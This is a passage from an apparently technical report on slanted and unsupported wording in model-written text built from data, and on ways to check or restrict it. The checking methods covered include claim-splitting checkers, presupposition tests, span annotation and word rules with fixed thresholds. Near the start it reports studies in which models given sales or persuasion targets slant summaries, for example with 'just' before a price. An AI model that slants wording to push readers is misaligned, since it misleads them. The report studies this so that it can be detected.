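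None of these experiments tested what a model knows or intends, so they don't show that models knowingly hide unsupported claims in their wording. Giannouris and colleagues deliberately define slant without reference to a model's beliefs. If an insurer tells a model to increase enrolment, the intention behind "just $8,900" is the insurer's.

"Drift" is a better word than "slant" when nobody has set a goal. Reviews mostly lost their enthusiasm when summarized, while some interviews became more negative and others less, so the models don't appear to have been pursuing an aim. Scientific findings mostly changed in one direction, but habits learned in training could produce that pattern. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident statements that apply widely, although they did not test this. The speeches are a mixed case because the prompt specified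 persuasion but no particular presupposition.

### What carries over to systems with slots

All these results come from free text, so they don't give an error rate for a system that fills slots. A record with four values offers less scope for choosing facts than a BBC article does, and a template offers none when it runs. But most of the changes concern words that a placeholder leaves alone:

| Change in free text | Template that a person has read | Sentence that a model writes around placeholders |
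|---|---|---|
| A number changes | Software prevents it | Software prevents it |
| An adverse fact goes missing | The template settles it in advance | Possible unless software checks for it |
| Favourable facts come first | The template settles it in advance | Possible |
| "Just" appears before a figure | A reviewer can remove it | Possible |
| One trial's result becomes a general truth | A reviewer can correct it | Possible |

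*JANUS* is the closest match to a system with placeholders because its models started from a fixed set of facts and kept nearly all of them. The shifts in framing and ordering would have remained even if the models had copied every fact perfectly. Hiding the values from the model, as in the university fee example, would stop it from choosing "just" because a figure is low, but a model with a sales target could still write "just" before whatever figure the software inserts.

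In the only direct comparison so far, a small study of brain-imaging reports by Fan and colleagues, reviewers counted more unsupported statements when a model chose the contents of the slots than when it wrote freely. The counts include every kind of unsupported statement, so they can't show how many came from slanted wording. Repeating the JANUS test with placeholders instead of numbers would measure that more directly.

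## Detecting and limiting what wording asserts

In the sentence "Norvale finally recovered to 1.26 million passengers despite steep fare rises of 4%", software inserted both figures, and the model chose everything else. A developer can control the model's wording by running a checker after the model writes, or by deciding beforehand which words the data support. A checker is easier to add to an existing system, but many checkers ignore words such as "finally" and "despite", which can assert things the data don't support.

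### What splitting a sentence loses

Checkers such as FActScore, which split a text into short claims, can miss unsupported wording for the same reason as the Licensing Oracle. A checker might reduce the Norvale sentence to "Norvale carried 1.26 million passengers" and "Norvale's fares rose by 4%". The record supports both claims, so the sentence gets a perfect score, even though the checker dropped "finally", "recovered", "despite" and "steep" and never tested them.

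The loss is often deliberate. The prompt in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) requires claims without logical connectives. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) instruct their model to keep only the factual core when a sentence mixes fact with opinion, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". This is sensible for fact-checking, since no source can settle whether a company is innovative, but readers of the original sentence still see the word "innovative".

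In other respects TriQua keeps more than most checkers. It stores each claim as a triple and attaches *qualifiers* for details such as time, cause or condition. Its prompt also preserves hedges such as "may" and verbs such as "began to". For Norvale, it might produce:

```
(Norvale, recovered to, 1.26 million passengers)
    despite: fare rises of 4%
```

The score is the fraction of units that are supported, where the triple counts as one unit and so does each qualifier. If the judge rejected only "despite", the sentence would score 1/2. The judge might also accept both units. Its prompt includes instructions to fill minor gaps with common sense and overlook differences in phrasing that don't change the meaning, so it could treat "recovered" as another word for "rose".

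On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9. This provides little evidence about connecting text, because the human scores were also based on short extracted facts.

Some prompts try to preserve meaning that is lost when a sentence is split into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list the relations in a sentence, including cause, contrast and concession, before splitting it, which makes a word like "despite" more likely to reach the judge. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) puts inferred content in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Those brackets hold context from the user's question, but a developer could also use them for presuppositions. Given "Passenger numbers recovered [after an earlier fall]", the judge could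 check the record for an earlier fall and would find none.

A checker that asks questions can introduce its own presuppositions. For example, "When did Norvale's slump end?" assumes there was a slump, which the checker should be testing. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) improved claim-checking by up to 2–5% by using questions that avoid such assumptions.

### Hedges and presuppositions as models read them

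Most citation metrics keep the sentence whole, but this helps only if the model that tests entailment understands everything the sentence conveys. Early chat models often did not. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another. "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" does not entail that they were inhabiting it. The researchers then put such sentences after a presupposition trigger, for example "The owner was aware that". In a separate test, they put plain statements after phrases such as "I hope", which leave open whether the statement is true. The table gives the share of cases in which people and models wrongly answered that the conclusion followed:

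| Source sentence | People | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge such as "allegedly" | 0% | 80% | 61% |
| Contains a hedge and follows a presupposition trigger | 1% | 87% | 70% |
| Follows a phrase such as "I hope" | 0% | 57% | 97% |

The triggers made most of the OpenAI models more likely to accept a conclusion, whether or not it was correct. These models are long out of date, and an earlier version of GPT-4 handled the hedges better. The mistake is serious in a checker, because it would lead the checker to approve a summary that turned "allegedly" into a fact.

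Later tests don't show that the problem has gone, though they use different tasks and so can't measure how much models have improved. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025), in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*, compared six open models' judgements of what sentences take for granted with those of people. The best model scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On verbs that describe a change of state, the group closest to "recovered", scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. Most of the models also agreed with people less on news articles than on fiction or dialogue, which is a drawback for checking reports.

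Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, tested GPT-5 and three other models on sentences such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit", which presupposes that Jack has a wetsuit. The models and 120 people rated how likely the presupposition was, from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's. It gave a 6 both for this sentence and for one whose condition was that Sara likes coffee, while people gave lower ratings when the condition was unrelated to the presupposition.

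GPT-5 did not necessarily misunderstand these sentences. According to the theories that Azin and colleagues describe, an irrelevant condition should lead readers to take the wetsuit for granted outright. GPT-5's average ratings were highest for irrelevant conditions, so on this point it was closer to the theories than people were. But a checker has to predict what readers will take from a text, so agreement with the theories is not enough. The study tests only possessives in "if" sentences, not words like "recovered".

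### Models and people as proofreaders

A model can mark the phrases in a text that are wrong or slanted and explain each mark, rather than give the whole text one score. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models do this for texts written from data, such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions, and for news articles containing propaganda. The researchers judged samples of the marks without knowing which model had made them. They accepted 49.5% of the models' marks as fully correct, and 56.4% of those from models that reason before answering. Paid workers who had passed a qualifying test did no better, at 45.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because half of their marks came from the harder propaganda task, which the workers did not do.

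For propaganda techniques such as loaded language, the best model's agreement with expert annotators was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.31. People also find it hard to mark slant consistently, and researchers in Song and colleagues' test likewise disagreed about "misleading" phrases.

Whether some of the models' flags count as mistakes depends on the standard. Kasner and colleagues counted it as an error when a model flagged a subjective phrase such as "long-lasting usage" as factually wrong. Under a strict definition of an unsupported claim, the model was right to flag the phrase if the data held nothing about how long the phone lasts, though "unsupported" would have been a better label than "wrong". Other flags were clearly mistaken, such as those that marked harmless rounding as misleading or wind speeds as missing from data that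 contained them.

Detailed guidelines raised one model's score for matching the researchers' own marks from 0.11 to 0.20. Guidelines for connecting text would therefore need to state whether "steep" counts as an error when the record contains no comparison. Marking 1,000 texts costs $3.60 with one of the better models and about $500 with the workers, so a model could mark every text and a person could review the marks. But this method can't mark facts that the text leaves out, and it is poorly suited to judging overall style.

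### Asking about certainty separately

A judge asked only whether a summary is faithful may overlook a dropped hedge, such as a missing "may". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) replaces that single question with 30 narrower ones in five groups. The six questions in one group deal only with certainty. They cover whether the summary drops hedges, turns a hypothesis into an established fact, or presents one study's claim as a general consensus. Other groups include questions about invented causes and claims attributed to the wrong person.

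The judge scores the text from 1 to 10 on each question, and software averages the scores within each group. A small neural network then turns the five averages into a verdict. It learns from human-labelled English examples how much weight to give each group.

The table shows how often the method gave the right verdict in languages other than English, giving equal weight to faithful and unfaithful texts. Guessing would score 50%. The judge was Qwen3 235B.

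| Method | Answers based on retrieved passages | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One general question | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Best competing method | 78.1% | 72.0% |
| Separate questions, judge decides the verdict | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| Separate questions, trained network decides | 81.6% | 74.9% |

For answers, asking separate questions added almost nothing by itself, and the gain came from training on labelled examples. For summaries, the questions produced most of the gain. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the full method scored only about 0.3 points higher than asking one general question on either test. Both tests also score overall faithfulness, so they don't measure how well the judge answered the six questions about certainty.

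The best version needs five calls to the judge per text, one for each group, instead of a single call. It also finds only what its questions cover. None of the 30 questions covers the summary's presuppositions, although a developer could easily add one that does.

### Words with fixed meanings

All these checkers look for faults in words that the model has already chosen. In an older approach, from weather forecasting, the data determine the words. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) reports that professional forecasters describing numerical data preferred different near-synonyms and even gave the same phrase different meanings. Some wrote "by evening" to mean about 6 p.m., while others meant midnight. In an example from Arria's blog post *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, written by one of the researchers, a reader who assumes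 the wrong hour could plan to unload a supply boat at 9 p.m.

In *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, Reiter and Sripada (2002) argue that people probably attach slightly different meanings to words in general. Their forecasting program, SumTime-Mousam, dealt with this by using the same rule for the same data every time and avoiding words that only a few forecasters used or that people interpreted differently. "By midnight" was a good choice because nearly everyone took it to mean midnight. Forecast users who compared the program's texts with those written by people tended to prefer the program's, partly for its choice of words. Restricting the vocabulary improved these forecasts for their readers, but forecasts are short and their readers want precision more than variety.

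The same method would work for Norvale. These rules restore the condition on a template's values, which a model leaves unwritten when it composes its own sentence:

| Word | Software may use it if | Result for Norvale |
|---|---|---|
| rose | The 2025 total is at least 1% above the 2024 total | Allowed, because the increase is 5% |
| recovered | The 2024 total was at least 3% below the 2023 total, and 2025 made up at least half of the loss | Barred, because the record has no 2023 total |
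| steep | Fares rose at least 3 percentage points faster than prices in general | Barred, because the record has no inflation figure |

Suppose Norvale finds its 2023 passenger total and adds it to the record. If the total was 1.25 million, passenger numbers fell by 4% in 2024 and more than made up the loss in 2025, so the rule allows "recovered". If the total was 1.40 million, Norvale lost 200,000 passengers and regained 60,000, or 30% of the loss. The rule then bars "recovered", but would allow it if the threshold were regaining a quarter of the loss.

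A person has to choose between a half and a quarter, because the data don't determine which is right. Norvale's press office would probably want a low threshold for "recovered" and a high one for "steep". An editor or subject expert who answers to the readers should choose instead, before seeing the year's figures. Letting the model choose would restore the freedom that the rule removed.

Setting good thresholds takes work. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) gathered knowledge from experts and existing texts for the weather program and another that wrote letters to help people stop smoking. In both projects, the main problem was that the knowledge was not good enough. Smiley and colleagues' ranges for verbs such as "edge up" and "skyrocket" could be a starting point for financial news, but not for ferry fares.

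A model can accidentally get around a list of banned words. If it cannot write "recovered", it may write "bounced back". A list of permitted words prevents this but makes the text stiffer. With either list, a true sentence can still mislead by what it leaves out.

Publishing a definition doesn't guarantee that readers will apply it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its likelihood terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries interpreted these terms. People understood them as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought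 their interpretations closer to the definition.

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A program that picks words by rule could choose "likely" and obey the definition, but readers might infer that "very likely" did not apply. The rule must therefore require the strongest term that fits, and the number should appear beside the term, as in "rose by 5%".

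### Comparing with a neutral version

Rules cover only words that someone has listed in advance. To find the others, a developer can compare the text with a plain version of the same facts, much as JANUS compared summaries written with and without a sales target. For Norvale, the plain version could be the template's text, which gives only the two passenger totals and the fare rise. Software can then list the words that the model's sentence adds, including "finally", "recovered", "despite" and "steep", and the developer should cut any that the record does not support. The comparison also shows that the model's sentence leaves out the 2024 total.

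The plain version should come from a template, because a model's neutral text may have some slant, as JANUS's neutral insurance summary did. But if a good template already exists, the developer could just publish its output. The comparison is worthwhile mainly when readers need something the template can't give them, such as an explanation for children.

Software that compares only the main assertions of two sentences can miss claims that rewording adds. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026), one model reworded claims in five styles and another rejected any version that changed the main assertion. One style turned "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" into "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." The main assertion is the same, but the new version adds a claim about what other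 people believe.

In a test with 2,400 judgements, people's acceptance of false claims varied with the style of wording, while their acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably. The effect was modest, and people also accepted many false claims in their original, plain wording, but it is a reason to compare the wording as well as the main assertion.

### Showing readers which words are the model's

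A system with placeholders knows exactly which characters software inserted, so it can show readers the difference at almost no cost. With the stored values in bold, the Norvale sentence would appear like this:

> **Norvale** finally recovered to **1.26 million** passengers despite steep fare rises of **4%**.

This is honest, but the reader still has to check most of the sentence. "Recovered", which the record doesn't support, appears in the same ordinary type as "passengers", which it does support. The bold figures might even make the rest look more reliable, which is the risk Solatorio saw in verified marks.

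A more useful display would highlight only the words that failed a rule or had no counterpart in the neutral version, and give the reason for each. Beside "recovered", it could show "no total before 2024". An editor who sees that note before publication can change the word to "rose", so readers don't need the note.
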